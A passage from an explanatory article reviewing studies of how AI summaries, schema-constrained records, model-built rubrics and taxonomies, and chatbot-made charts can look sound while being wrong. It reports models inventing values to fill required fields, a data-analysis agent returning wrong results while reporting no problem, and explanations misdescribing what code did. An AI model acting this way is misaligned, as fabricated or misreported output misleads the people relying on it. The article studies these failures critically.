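The gaps in faithfulness are modest, at most half a point on a five-point scale. Liu and colleagues didn't count generics or changes of tense, so we can't tell from their results whether overgeneralisation has declined since 2025.

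### Changed framing and what people buy

A summary can change a reader's impression without widening any claim. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) asked models to summarise Amazon reviews of electronics and interviews from the broadcasters NPR and CNN. A separate model, GPT-4o-mini, labelled each original and each summary as positive, neutral or negative. The two labels differed in 26.42% of cases.

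None of the summarising models was a leading one even at the time of the study. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* lists them as Phi-3-mini-4k-Instruct, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Gemma-3-27B-IT and GPT-3.5-turbo.

A changed label doesn't always mean the summary is wrong. An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), gives the example of a customer who liked a tablet's price and apps, complained about its storage and decided to return it. GPT-4o-mini labelled the review neutral but labelled GPT-3.5-turbo's summary negative. Since the customer was returning the tablet, the summary may reflect the customer's verdict better than the review's neutral label.

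The labels are also imperfect. In a check on 500 reviews, Alessa and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini's labels matched the customers' star ratings 92% of the time. If the labels on a review and its summary each had an independent 8% chance of being wrong, at least one would be wrong in about 15% of pairs (1 − 0.92²). The two labels are probably wrong together more often than they would be if their errors were independent, but some of the 26% is likely to be labelling error.

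The researchers then tested whether framing affects decisions by having 70 people read either original product reviews or AI summaries of them, for products such as headsets, headlamps and radios. People said they would buy the product in 84% of cases after reading a summary and 52% after reading an original review. The difference is 32 percentage points, a relative increase of about 60%, although the university describes it as "32% more likely".

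This is strong evidence that framing can change a decision, but Alessa and colleagues picked summaries with extreme changes. They explain in their reply to a peer reviewer that these summaries wrongly turned neutral or negative reviews into positive ones. People were also willing to pay 4.5% more for the same product after reading one of these summaries.

Summaries like that were rare. In the earlier version of the paper, which covered four of the models, about 4% of Amazon summaries turned a neutral or negative review positive. The most common change was from positive to neutral, which would presumably discourage buyers, so the experiment can't show that AI summaries raise sales on average. The peer reviewer also objected that the study included no human summaries, so it's unclear whether people would change the tone less often.

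The paper's figure for invention, 60.33%, comes from a fact-checking test, not from summaries. The researchers showed models true news items from after their training had ended, along with negated versions, and asked whether each was true. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* wrongly reported that AI hallucinated 60% of the time when asked about the products.

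### Google's AI Overviews

Google shows most people summaries more often than they ask for them. Its AI Overviews are short answers, written by a version of its Gemini model, that appear above the search results with links to sources. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026 and got 7,583 Overviews. They used another model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, to split the Overviews into 98,020 claims and compare each claim with the pages its Overview cited.

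About one claim in nine (11.0%) lacked support:

- 7.0% of claims appeared in none of the cited pages. One Overview said that tickets for the 2026 Coachella festival were on sale at AXS, a site that no cited page mentioned.
- 2.7% contradicted a cited page. An Overview said that the Artemis II mission orbits the Moon, but its source said that the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit.
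- 1.4% concerned a point on which the cited pages disagreed, such as the year a film came out.

Human annotators agreed with the model's verdict on 98 of 100 sampled claims. The Overviews averaged about 13 claims each, and only 41.9% of them had support for every claim.

An unsupported claim can still be true. AXS may well have been selling Coachella tickets, and the model could have learned this in training or from a page it didn't cite. The audit also missed some support. The researchers couldn't read social media and video pages. If those pages backed every doubtful claim in the Overviews that cited them, the unsupported share would fall to about 5.3%. Weather pages had often changed by the time the researchers saved them, so a temperature that was correct when Google showed it could look invented.

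Human writers also add true claims that their sources don't support. When Liu and colleagues checked science summaries only against their sources, the human-written ones scored below the models' average. Their scores rose when the researchers allowed outside evidence, because the writers had added correct background. An unsupported claim in an Overview is a problem because the reader can't confirm it by following the links.

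Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, measured support and accuracy separately. In September 2026 they asked Google 3,611 questions from HealthBench, a medical test that OpenAI uses. They estimated that the linked pages supported 56.7% of the statements with links (95% confidence interval 45.3% to 68.6%). One unsupported statement in an Overview was advice to a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head.

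A model then graded the Overviews against criteria written by doctors. Accuracy had almost no correlation with support from the cited pages (0.01), and Overviews that cited nothing scored about as well as those with links. One possible reason is that Gemini writes mainly from what it learned in training and finds matching pages afterwards, though the study couldn't test this.

The two audits found that 11% and roughly 43% of statements were unsupported. Agnoli and colleagues attribute part of the gap to their questions being harder than the trending searches, half of which were about sport. They also checked each statement against the pages linked to it, whereas Xu and colleagues accepted support from any page the Overview cited. Agnoli and colleagues corrected for their checking software being stricter than people. Human coders who reviewed 100 of the statements still found a third of them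 unsupported.

Missing content accounted for 89% of the accuracy points the Overviews lost, and stated errors for 11%. The Overviews earned only 21.6% of the available points for completeness, although the doctors had written their criteria for longer chatbot answers.

Errors in what the Overviews did say could still be serious. For 2,065 of the questions, doctors had named a specific inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid, such as advice to check blood levels every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. The Overview made such a claim in 22.2% of those cases.

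## Data and frameworks that are well formed but wrong

An AI Overview consists of sentences, so it has room for a doubt or a qualification. A database record often has none. A program that stores invoices, for example, may ask an LLM to turn each one into JSON, a text format that pairs field names with values:

`{"supplier": "Hartley Paper", "total": 412.50, "payment_days": 30}`

A schema lists the fields a record must have and the type of value each field accepts. For example, a schema for invoice data might require `payment_days` to be a whole number. If an invoice gives no payment period and the model makes up a value of 30, the record still conforms.

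### How constrained decoding works

Models sometimes leave out a field or put a number in quotation marks, and either mistake can stop the program that receives the record. Constrained decoding prevents this by limiting what the model can write. *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (2026) describes the procedure, which repeats for every token:

1. The model computes a probability for each possible next token.
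2. The software checks which of those tokens could follow the text so far without breaking the schema.
3. It sets the probability of every other token to zero.
4. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
5. It picks the next token from the ones that remain.

For an allowed token, then,

new probability = old probability ÷ total probability of all allowed tokens

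Suppose a model is filling in the `payment_days` field from an invoice that gives no payment period. It assigns a probability of 0.90 to "not stated", 0.06 to 30 and 0.04 to 60 (treating each as a single token). The schema allows only whole numbers, so the software removes "not stated" and rescales the other two probabilities to add up to 1, which gives 0.6 for 30 and 0.4 for 60. The record is now certain to contain a wrong value, although the model strongly favoured the right answer. Anyone reading the record sees a common payment period and no sign that "not stated" was removed.

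Allowing an empty field can solve this if the model puts its 0.90 on the empty value, because the software then has nothing to remove and the probabilities don't change. But a model might put 0.88 on the words "not stated" and only 0.02 on the empty value. The software removes "not stated", the allowed tokens add up to 0.12, and 30 is still the most likely entry.

| Entry | Number required | Empty value allowed, model favours it | Empty value allowed, model favours words |
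|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | not allowed | 0.90 | 0.17 |
| 30 | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.50 |
| 60 | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.33 |

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that the procedure does no harm if the schema permits the right answer, because rescaling divides that answer's probability by numbers no greater than 1 and so never lowers it. If 30 had been correct, its probability would have risen from 0.06 to 0.6. The proof doesn't cover the invoice, where the schema excludes the right answer and reduces its probability from 0.90 to zero. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) shows that the distortion depends on how much probability the model gave to permitted continuations, which here was only 0.10.

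The software also works one token at a time, which is why Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) call it myopic in *The Format Tax*. If an invoice contains "30 to 45 days", the model may begin with 30, which the schema allows. The software then blocks "to", so the field contains only 30.

### Required fields with nothing to put in them

*PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) tested what models do when a form has a field for information the source doesn't contain. In one test, Usman gave 13 models social media posts and asked how people were reacting. The posts included counts of likes and replies but not the text of any reply, so any description of the reaction had to be made up. The models answered in prose, in a form where every field had an "insufficient evidence" or empty option, or in a form where every field required a real value.

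| Model | Invented a reaction in prose | In a form with a way out | In a form without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |

Haiku refused to fill in the last form in all 40 trials, so it scored 0%. Opus refused in 39 of 53. Refusing is honest, but a program that parses the reply as JSON will treat it as a crash.

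In this part of the study, the form was only an instruction in the prompt and no software blocked tokens, so GPT-5.5 could have replied in prose, as Haiku did. In OpenAI's missing-image test, GPT-5.2 similarly answered far more often under strict format rules than under lenient ones.

Usman then ran five smaller open models with constrained decoding and a form that let them decline. In about 200 trials, they never declined to give the crowd's mood, its themes or a typical reaction, and they declined to give the level of controversy 12 times. This matches the last column of the invoice table, where the empty value is available but the model gives it little probability.

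Usman concludes that the form causes the inventions, but only some of the results support that. Sonnet and eight of the nine open models already invented a reaction in at least 82% of their prose answers, so a form could not raise their rates much. The clearest evidence is GPT-5.5's rise from 2% in prose to 100% with the form, but that comes from one model and 40 trials per format.

An entry chosen from a fixed list deserves more suspicion than a sentence, because the model had no way to qualify it. For a second set of inputs, Usman gave models support tickets for phone calls that nobody had transcribed. GPT-5.5 had to choose the customer's mood from a fixed list, and it invented one in all 20 trials. It had a free-text field for the customer's words, and there it wrote that no quote was available. When the tickets included a transcript, GPT-5.5 and the three Claude models filled in every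 field correctly.

### Valid records with wrong values

Most fields do have an answer in the source. Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026), in *The Structured Output Benchmark*, tested how often 21 models find it. Each model received a text, a question and a schema. The researchers scored the form of each record (schema validity) separately from its contents (value accuracy):

value accuracy = values that exactly match the reference ÷ values in the reference

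GPT-5.4 passed the form check 99.3% of the time, but it got only 79.8% of values right, and 46.9% of its records were perfect. The share of perfect records is much lower than the share of correct values because one mistake keeps a record from being perfect.

These averages mostly describe short Wikipedia passages, which carry 93% of the weight in the overall values score. The other sources were harder.

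| Source | Records | Best value accuracy | Best score with partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia passages | 5,000 | 83.0% | 88.7% |
| Document images | 209 | 67.2% | 83.7% |
| Meeting transcripts | 115 | 23.7% | 46.4% |

The models worked from text versions of the images and meetings, so their ability to interpret images or audio can't explain the low scores. The transcripts were about eight times as long as the Wikipedia passages, and most of their schemas were more complicated.

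Some of the mistakes would mislead anyone who used the record. In one meeting the speakers gave a target market aged 15 to 35, and a model recorded "25 to 35". Other answers were marked wrong only because the scoring required an exact match, such as "United States" for "American" and "First of December" for "December 1st". Correct items in a different order from the reference also lost marks. For meetings, the partial-credit score, which rewards shared words, is almost twice the exact-match score, so the figure of 23.7% overstates how often the models misunderstood them. Partial credit is also imperfect, because it still gives nothing for "United States" and gives some credit for "25 to 35".

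Singh and colleagues also switched off reasoning wherever the provider allowed it, because they regard the task as closer to copying than to problem solving. Models that reason first might do better. The researchers' company, JigsawStack, makes Interfaze-Beta, which ranked sixth overall. OpenAI has since released stronger models than GPT-5.4, so the gap between form and content is a more durable finding than any one score.

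Constrained decoding did little to close that gap. Singh and colleagues tested three models on the meeting transcripts with providers enforcing the schema, and value accuracy changed by −0.7 to +3.3 percentage points. *Lot Machine* (2026) found a small but consistent gain for most models that extracted data from auction catalogues. In *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026), the technique raised the share of valid output from five small models to 100%, from as low as 78.6%. It fixed missing fields and numbers wrongly placed in quotation marks, but not errors caused by misunderstood instructions.

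When a schema is complicated, the output may not even be valid. *ExtractBench* (2026) repeated 210 extractions with the providers' schema enforcement turned on, and the number of valid outputs fell from 107 to 77, partly because each provider supports only some of the rules a schema can contain.

Enforcing a schema can also replace visible failures with hidden ones. Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner (2026), in *LLMStructBench*, had 22 open models extract data from 995 messages, such as requests for sick leave. They compared a prompt that described the schema with the same approach plus enforcement:

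| Result across all models | Prompt only | Prompt and enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs that failed completely | 1,597 | 18 |
| Missing fields or values | 2,879 | 1,169 |
| Wrong or extra values | 14,171 | 20,652 |
| Perfect records | 7,791 | 7,646 |

Some of the extra wrong values must come from outputs that would otherwise have failed, since an unreadable record has no values to count, but that can't be the whole explanation. For the 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, only one output had failed without enforcement, yet perfect records fell from 433 to 364 with it. Users can tell that something went wrong when an output fails completely, but a wrong value is harder to notice because it looks like any other value.

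A wrong value matters more when a program acts on it. *When JSON Is Not Enough* (Li, 2026) introduces OrderBench, a test in which models turn restaurant customers' requests into orders that a till could process. Four open models each handled 300 requests with schema enforcement and the same 300 without it. The strongest, GPT-OSS 120B, produced correctly formatted output every time, but its orders were correct only 83.0% of the time without enforcement and 81.3% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

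Checking the format could not catch some of the errors. A customer asked for two vegan bowls, "only one with avocado", and Qwen3-30B ordered avocado in both. A customer with a peanut allergy asked for satay noodles, and the smallest model, Gemma-2-2B, accepted the order. With the format enforced, all of Gemma's orders were valid in form, but only 2.0% were correct. In 41.7% of cases, it accepted an order that it should have refused or queried.

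GPT-OSS did better than its figure suggests, because an order counted as correct only if it matched the reference in every detail, including the customer's stated allergies and diet. With enforcement, the model made the right choice between accepting, refusing and asking a question 98.7% of the time, and it accepted no unsafe orders. The requests were artificial and the menu had only seven items, so the percentages don't predict how a real restaurant's system would perform.

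### Does a required format weaken reasoning?

Researchers have disagreed since 2024 about whether requiring a particular format makes models reason worse. Tam and colleagues reported that year that models reasoned less accurately when they had to answer in formats such as JSON, and that stricter formats reduced accuracy more. The software company dottxt replied that the comparison was unfair. Park and colleagues showed, also in 2024, that blocking tokens to enforce a format can distort a model's output.

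Lee and colleagues tested whether models lose accuracy when a prompt asks for a format or when constrained decoding enforces it. They gave six open models maths, science and logic questions in four formats. In 144 comparisons with free text, accuracy fell significantly in 72 and rose significantly in four. Qwen3-32B, for instance, averaged 67.1% in free text. It lost 5.8 points when the prompt asked for a format and 8.0 when software also enforced it.

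Most of the damage came from asking for a format rather than enforcing it. Lee and colleagues found a significant effect in 39 combinations of model, task and format, and 36 of them showed it without enforcement. Three recent commercial models lost almost nothing on average when asked for a format, and often improved. Enforcement could still cause large losses in particular cases. GPT-5.4-nano, for example, lost 59.4 points on maths when it had to write XML.

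Fan (2026) argues in *Capacity, Not Format* that how much accuracy a model loses by answering in JSON depends on how close it is to its limits. On hard maths problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 89.3% in free text and 88.7% in JSON, while Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.7% to 52.5%.

Haiku's result seems to contradict Lee and colleagues, who found that the same model did slightly better on maths with a format. The likely explanation is the size of Fan's form. Its instructions ran to 1,774 characters, and the model had to write out its understanding of the problem, the known values, the approach and a check of each step. Many of Haiku's answers hit the length limit before they were complete. This is a problem for anyone who sets such a limit, but it isn't evidence that JSON impairs reasoning.

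GPT-4o-mini's result is better evidence for Fan's argument. It lost 28 points, and the loss remained when Fan gave it four times as much space. Stronger models can lose points too. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0%, a difference of seven answers out of 133.

The evidence that structured formats don't harm reasoning comes from fairer comparisons. Fan cites work by Yuan and colleagues, who found no causal effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios. Nguyen and colleagues kept the prompt and expected format the same and changed only whether the format was enforced. Across the open models they tested, enforcement either left accuracy unchanged or improved it. But all their questions had answers that fitted the form, so the experiment didn't test cases like the invoice without a payment period.

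These results are compatible. Blocking tokens does little harm when the right answer fits the required format and the software handles that format well. Having to work out an answer while following a complicated format can make a weaker model perform much worse, but it affects the best models much less.

Letting the model reason in ordinary text before it fills in the form recovers most of the lost accuracy. In Fan's experiment, it recovered about 80% of the loss for Haiku and 87% for GPT-4o-mini. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* reports that drafting an answer first raised a one-billion-parameter model's score on school maths from 15.2% to 39.0%.

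Field order matters for the same reason. One schema in the Structured Output Benchmark is for judging whether two film directors have the same nationality, and it puts the verdict field before the reasoning field. If a model fills them in that order, its "reasoning" is a post-hoc explanation of the verdict.

### Frameworks that decide the answer

A reader can check a record against its source, but a decision framework may not have one. If someone asks a model how to choose between two printers, the model may propose criteria and weights that don't come from any particular document. The resulting table can rank the wrong printer first even if every fact in it is correct.

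Suppose printer A scores 8 out of 10 on cost and 5 on quality, while printer B scores 5 and 9. A higher score on cost means a cheaper printer. The total for each is

weight of cost × cost score + weight of quality × quality score

With a weight of 0.6 on cost and 0.4 on the other criterion, A wins by 6.8 to 6.6. With equal weights, B wins by 7.0 to 6.5. The two tie when cost has a weight of 4/7, or about 0.57, and A wins above that. If a model proposes 0.6, that weight therefore determines which printer wins, although it looks like a harmless default.

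Overlapping categories can have the same effect and be harder to notice. Suppose the model splits cost into purchase price and running costs, scores both kinds of cost as before and gives all three criteria equal weight. Cost then makes up two-thirds of the total weight.

| Criteria | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost 0.6, quality 0.4 | 6.8 | 6.6 |
| Cost 0.5, quality 0.5 | 6.5 | 7.0 |
| Purchase price ⅓, running costs ⅓, quality ⅓ | 7.0 | 6.3 |

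A wins again because cost now makes up two thirds of the total, even though the weights look even. Splitting quality into print quality and durability would favour B in the same way.

Checking the arithmetic won't reveal a missing category. If option B won't fit on the user's desk and the framework has no row for size, the recommendation can be useless even when every number in the table is right.

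### Evidence on model-made categories

Few studies test frameworks people use for everyday decisions. Most of the evidence concerns specialised kinds: rubrics (checklists for grading answers), taxonomies (which sort items into a hierarchy) and codebooks (which researchers use to label passages in interviews).

The strongest evidence of missing criteria comes from grading rubrics. *RubricBench* (2026) compared rubrics written by models with those written by people. The best method, which started from categories people had chosen, covered 53.8% of the human criteria. In some model-written rubrics, over 70% of the items matched nothing in the human ones. An unmatched item may still be sensible, but some caused clear grading errors. One rubric led a grader to mark down a correct refusal for "missing code" and reward an invented solution.

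*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of this research, reports that replacing model-written rubrics with human ones improved graders' accuracy by an average of 27% on 1,147 pairs of answers. The researchers chose difficult pairs, so the gain on ordinary ones may be smaller.

Overlap is harder to see because each category can look reasonable by itself. *From Plausible Hierarchies to Useful Taxonomies* (2026) examined taxonomies that AI agents had built from customer feedback and measured leakage, which reflects how far concepts spread across branches that should be separate. Leakage was 35–76% in the generated taxonomies and about 20% in the reference ones. A reader who approves categories one at a time would miss this, because the fault is in how the categories relate to one another. Checking only that every topic has a place can make the problem worse, because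 the easiest way to pass that check is to add a category for every term.

Experts' taxonomies also contain overlapping categories. *TaxoBench* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) compared model-made taxonomies of research papers with those in 72 published surveys. An AI judge found overlapping categories in 75.9% of the models' taxonomies, and a similar automatic test found them in 80.6% of the experts'. The judge also found missing core branches in 77.5% of the models' taxonomies, but the researchers had no comparable figure for experts and call this evidence weak.

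A firmer result is that the model-made taxonomies were shallower than the experts'. The experts' taxonomies averaged 4.86 levels, and none of 70 sets of model-made taxonomies averaged more than 3.97. Telling GPT-5 to use about five levels raised its average to 4.86, but it did this mostly by splitting topics into fragments. Two thirds of its lowest categories then held a single paper.

Models did better at deciding which papers belong together. On a scale where 0% is chance agreement and 100% is identical groups, their groupings scored about 36% for agreement with the experts'. Two human annotators who sorted papers from scratch scored 23% for agreement with each other. But on all ten topics that Zhang and colleagues compared, the annotators' hierarchies and category names were closer to the experts' than the models' were.

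Other studies found model-made categories about as good as human ones, or better:

- In *How Well Do LLMs Generate Taxonomies in the SE Domain?* (2026), which covers software engineering, a method called TnT-LLM scored within 0.02 points of human taxonomies on average across twelve criteria. Another method, CLIMB, scored almost one point lower and did especially badly on overlap.
- In *Large Language Models in Thematic Analysis* (2025), evaluators who didn't know the origin of the interview codes preferred the model's in 58 of 95 choices. They complained of fragmentation and redundancy in the model's codes, but they found overlap in the human codes as well.

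People's preference for a set of categories is weak evidence that the set is complete, just as their preference for smooth summaries was weak evidence that the summaries were accurate. Still, these results show that models can sometimes build good categories. How good the categories seem depends on the method used to build them and the human standard they are compared with.

There may also be no single right set of codes. In *Who Writes the Codebook?*, Tamme, Hantel and Schepers (2026) gave eight models the same interviews from one organisation and asked each for a codebook on each of six themes. GPT-4.1 averaged 15 codes per theme and DeepSeek 25. For comments about workload, Claude Opus 4.8 had separate codes for working hours, the causes of heavy workloads, protected time and stress. GPT-4.1 had one code for intensity and sustainability, one for setting priorities and one for switching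 between tasks. A manager could use Claude's codebook to find out how often staff complained about long hours, but not GPT-4.1's, because it had no separate code for working hours.

The models also disagreed about what can be measured in ordered levels, such as low, medium and high satisfaction. On employee engagement, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave ordered levels to 15 of its 16 codes, while DeepSeek gave them to none of its 27. Someone using Haiku's codebook might report a rise or fall that someone using DeepSeek's couldn't.

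Running the same model again wouldn't reveal this kind of error. Tamme and colleagues measured reliability on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Repeated runs of one model with its own codebook agreed at 0.76 to 0.92, while different models applying the same codebook agreed at only about 0.69. High agreement between runs can therefore give false confidence in a pattern specific to one model.

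The study has no human codebook for comparison, so it can't show which model was right. Each model also wrote only one codebook per theme, so some of the differences might also have appeared between two codebooks from the same model.

There is less evidence on weights. Some are plainly conventions. *Rubricon* (2026), a system that writes rubrics automatically, labels each criterion Critical, Major or Minor and converts the labels to 5, 3 and 1. An answer that meets one Critical criterion therefore outscores an answer that meets one Major and one Minor, by 5 to 4. With weights of 3, 2 and 1, the two would tie.

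The Analytic Hierarchy Process is a more careful way to set weights. A person compares the criteria two at a time, and the method derives weights from these comparisons and checks whether the comparisons contradict each other. For example, someone who says that cost matters twice as much as quality, and quality twice as much as speed, would contradict themselves by saying that speed matters more than cost.

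*Integrating the Analytic Hierarchy Process with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that some earlier studies found LLMs made these pairwise comparisons well, others found them unreliable, and many left out the consistency check. Even when included, the check can't show whose priorities the weights express. If cost and quality are the only criteria, there is just one comparison and nothing for it to contradict, so weights that favour either printer A or printer B will pass.

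## Hidden choices in generated charts and interfaces

A chart usually shows only the result of the choices that went into it, whereas a table that ranks two printers shows its scores, and a careful user can ask about the weights. Chatbots now routinely draw charts. Anthropic's *Claude now creates interactive charts, diagrams and visualizations*, for example, announces charts that Claude builds inside a conversation and adjusts as the conversation continues.

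*Vibe Visualizing* (Lee, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes two people who separately asked ChatGPT about the same film data. Each got a line chart of budgets and box-office takings by year. The charts had almost the same design but showed opposite trends, because ChatGPT had averaged each year's films in one session and added them up in the other.

For example, suppose studios release two films at $50 million each in the first year and six at $30 million each in the second.

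| | First year | Second year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of films | 2 | 6 | three times as many |
| Total budget | $100 million | $180 million | up 80% |
| Mean budget | $50 million | $30 million | down 40% |

The two measures are related by

total budget = number of films × mean budget

The number of films triples and the mean falls to 0.6 of its old value, so the total becomes 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 times what it was. The total rises whenever the number of films grows by a larger factor than the mean shrinks by.

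Both lines are correct. The total shows how much studios spent, and the mean shows how much the average film cost. But an investor who used the total to judge whether films are getting more expensive would draw the wrong conclusion. The axis label "Budget ($ million)" fits either chart, and checking the arithmetic wouldn't reveal the problem. A reader who knows roughly what films cost might notice that $180 million is a lot for one film, but only if they stopped to compare the axis with what they know.

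### What a model decides before it draws

Choosing between a mean and a total is one of several decisions behind even a simple chart.

| Decision | Example | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Which rows to keep | Drop films with no recorded budget | Early years contain only famous, expensive films |
| How to join files | Keep only films that appear in both the budget file and the takings file | Films missing from either file disappear |
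| How to aggregate | Use the total, mean or median | The trend reverses |
| Which scale | Start the axis at $28 million | A fall from $32 million to $30 million looks like a halving |
| Which default | Open the page with only action films selected | Readers take one genre for the whole industry |
| What to leave out | Don't show the number of films per year | A year with two films looks as reliable as one with 200 |

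Joins can also duplicate data. If a film has two directors and the directors' file has a row for each, joining it to the film file and adding up the budgets counts that film's budget twice. Fekete, Hu and colleagues (2026) note in *Human-Data Interaction, Exploration, and Visualization Systems in the AI Era* that most charting systems assume a single table, and that hiding the joins used to build it introduces subtle errors.

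People made these mistakes long before chatbots did. *Surfacing Visualization Mirages* (McNutt, Kindlmann and Correll, 2020) uses the term "mirage" for a chart that seems to support a message until someone looks more closely at the chart, the data or the analysis. One of its examples uses real figures on countries' energy use from 2000 to 2012. In 2012 the total drops sharply, which might suggest a worldwide move to save energy, but the mean rises sharply. Both changes are caused by missing data. Many countries had no figure for 2012, which lowered the total. Those that did were members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that use more energy than others, so the mean rose.

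When a chatbot generates a chart that aggregates data, the user may never find out that there was a choice between a sum and a mean. An analyst who builds the chart by hand knows about the choice because they have to pick one from a menu.

Some choices have no single right answer. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, gave 150 Claude agents the same ten years of stock-market data and six questions, including how trading volume had changed. The middle half of the agents' answers on volume spanned 10.7 percentage points a year. Whether agents counted shares or dollars explained 95% of the variance. Among agents that used the same measure, the middle half spanned at most 0.25 points. Both measures are reasonable, but when the share price rises, the dollar figure can grow even if people trade fewer shares. The disagreement remained almost unchanged after AI reviewers commented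 on the reports.

The wording of a request can influence these decisions too. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran 4,946 AI analyses of three datasets and used an AI auditor to discard the one-third of analyses that had clear faults in method. The remaining analyses still reached opposite conclusions. AI analysts strongly encouraged to look for support for a hypothesis found it 34 to 66 percentage points more often, depending on the dataset, than those told the hypothesis was implausible.

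Human experts also disagree. Bertran and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 29 teams examined whether football referees gave more red cards to darker-skinned players. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not. But readers who see one chart from one AI analysis have no second result to show them that another reasonable choice would have changed the finding.

### Code that runs

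A model that writes code for a chart gets an error message if a file is missing or a command is misspelled, but not if it adds up budgets that it should have averaged. Code that runs without errors may therefore still produce a chart that doesn't answer the user's question.

*Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) examined DS-STAR, an AI data-analysis agent that repeatedly checks its own work. It scored zero on 580 of 1,054 tasks. In 405 of those failures, it returned a wrong result that looked normal and reported no problem. One task asked for two top-five rankings side by side. The agent's code didn't specify how to match their rows, so the computer paired each row of one ranking with every row of the other and produced a tidy table of 25 rows. In another task, a join removed a whole year of data without raising an error.

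An empty result can be just as misleading. *DataSage* (2025) describes an analysis of whether a summer marketing campaign had affected sales. One file stored dates as text and the other as date values, so no rows matched. This kind of failure leads to the conclusion that the campaign had no impact, although the code hasn't compared anything.

The accompanying text may not match the code either. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) gives the example of a query that included trial accounts and an explanation that described them as excluded. A manager who read the explanation carefully would be more confident in the wrong figure.

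Yan and colleagues built a system that checks each operation against the data before or after it runs. Errors in joining and reshaping data fell from 12.4% of delivered answers to 3.7%, but errors in choosing the data fell only from 17.6% to 15.6%. Software can detect that a join has no matching column, but it has more trouble determining which years or customers the user meant.

Better models avoid many of these errors. In *Agentic coding without the cloud* (2026), models prepared survey data for analysis. The best, Gemma 4 31B, produced data that gave the same results as the reference data in all six regressions. The worst, Ministral 3 14B, wrote scripts that ran without warnings and produced data that looked plausible. The researchers found its errors only by comparing the data with the reference cell by cell.

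Interactive pages can fail in more ways than single charts. In *DashArena*, Wang and Deng (2026) asked seven models to build dashboards, pages of linked charts with controls such as filters. GPT-5.5, the most reliable, produced a page that loaded properly 85.8% of the time. Loading failures are obvious, but Wang and Deng also inspected 30 dashboards that loaded and responded without errors, and found defects in 21. The main problem was wrong data or calculations in seven, poor presentation in six, missing analysis in five and faulty controls in three. In one case, a filter removed a comparison group and the dashboard treated the group's value as zero.

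The models wrote each dashboard in one attempt, without the testing and repair that coding agents now do. Agents would probably produce fewer pages that don't load, but a false zero would not trigger an error for them to repair.

### Twenty novices and 178 charts

The two film charts come from the most detailed study so far of how untrained people deal with such problems. Lee and colleagues recruited 20 people aged 18 to 30, 14 of them students. None had training or professional experience in data analysis or design, or any experience with charting tools, including Excel. Each participant received data on films or cars and three tasks, such as showing a film investor which genres usually perform better. They worked with ChatGPT for as long as they liked, then wrote down three to five insights per task. The study produced 60 sessions and 178 charts.

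Three of the researchers, all with experience in chart design, assessed every session. They judged 22 charts unusable (nobody could interpret them) and another 20 less usable (they allowed little or only trivial interpretation). ChatGPT didn't identify any of these 42 charts as problematic. In 12 cases it didn't mention the issue, and in the other 30 it suggested an improvement but presented it as optional.

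Many of the remaining charts had smaller flaws. The researchers counted 70 cases of missing units and 50 of truncated axes. They also found that ChatGPT had misinterpreted 33 charts, for example by describing a colour code that wasn't there.

Participants tried to verify the data only three times in the 60 sessions, mostly by asking ChatGPT which equations or methods it had used. The researchers counted requests typed into the chat, so they would have missed anyone who silently compared a chart with the data file. But participants also rated their intention to check at 2.93 on a five-point scale, lower than their confidence in the results (3.73) and their satisfaction (3.93).

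Several participants said they didn't fully trust ChatGPT, but this rarely led them to check its work. They tended to react when something looked wrong, such as overlapping labels, but a chart that shows totals when it should show means doesn't look wrong. Many also treated a chart's clarity as a reason to trust it. One called a chart "very understandable, clear and easy to understand", although that person's charts averaged 2.4 design flaws each.

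Participants couldn't always fix the faults they noticed. They tried to remove visual clutter 16 times and failed 11 times. Each request could make ChatGPT redraw the whole chart, and one person said that a small adjustment "completely wrecked the entire chart".

Participants wrote 11 factually wrong insights, none of them copied from ChatGPT. Ten came from charts that the researchers had marked as unusable, less usable, cluttered or poorly designed. This suggests that flawed charts misled people, but flaws were so common that many correct insights must have come from flawed charts too.

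### Delegating and deciding

To examine whether people who took more control got better charts, the researchers grouped the sessions by what participants had typed. In 37 "Decision-maker" sessions, the person specified a chart design, questioned the output, or did both. In 23 "Delegator" sessions, the person did neither.

| | Delegator | Decision-maker |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts per session | 1.5 | 3.8 |
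| Sessions that ended after one prompt | 65% | 8% |
| Design flaws per chart | 1.33 | 1.59 |
| Unusable charts, per chart | 0 | 0.152 |
| Problematic or ambiguous requests, per prompt | 0.029 | 0.229 |
| Inconsistent analysis decisions, per response | 0.324 | 0.136 |

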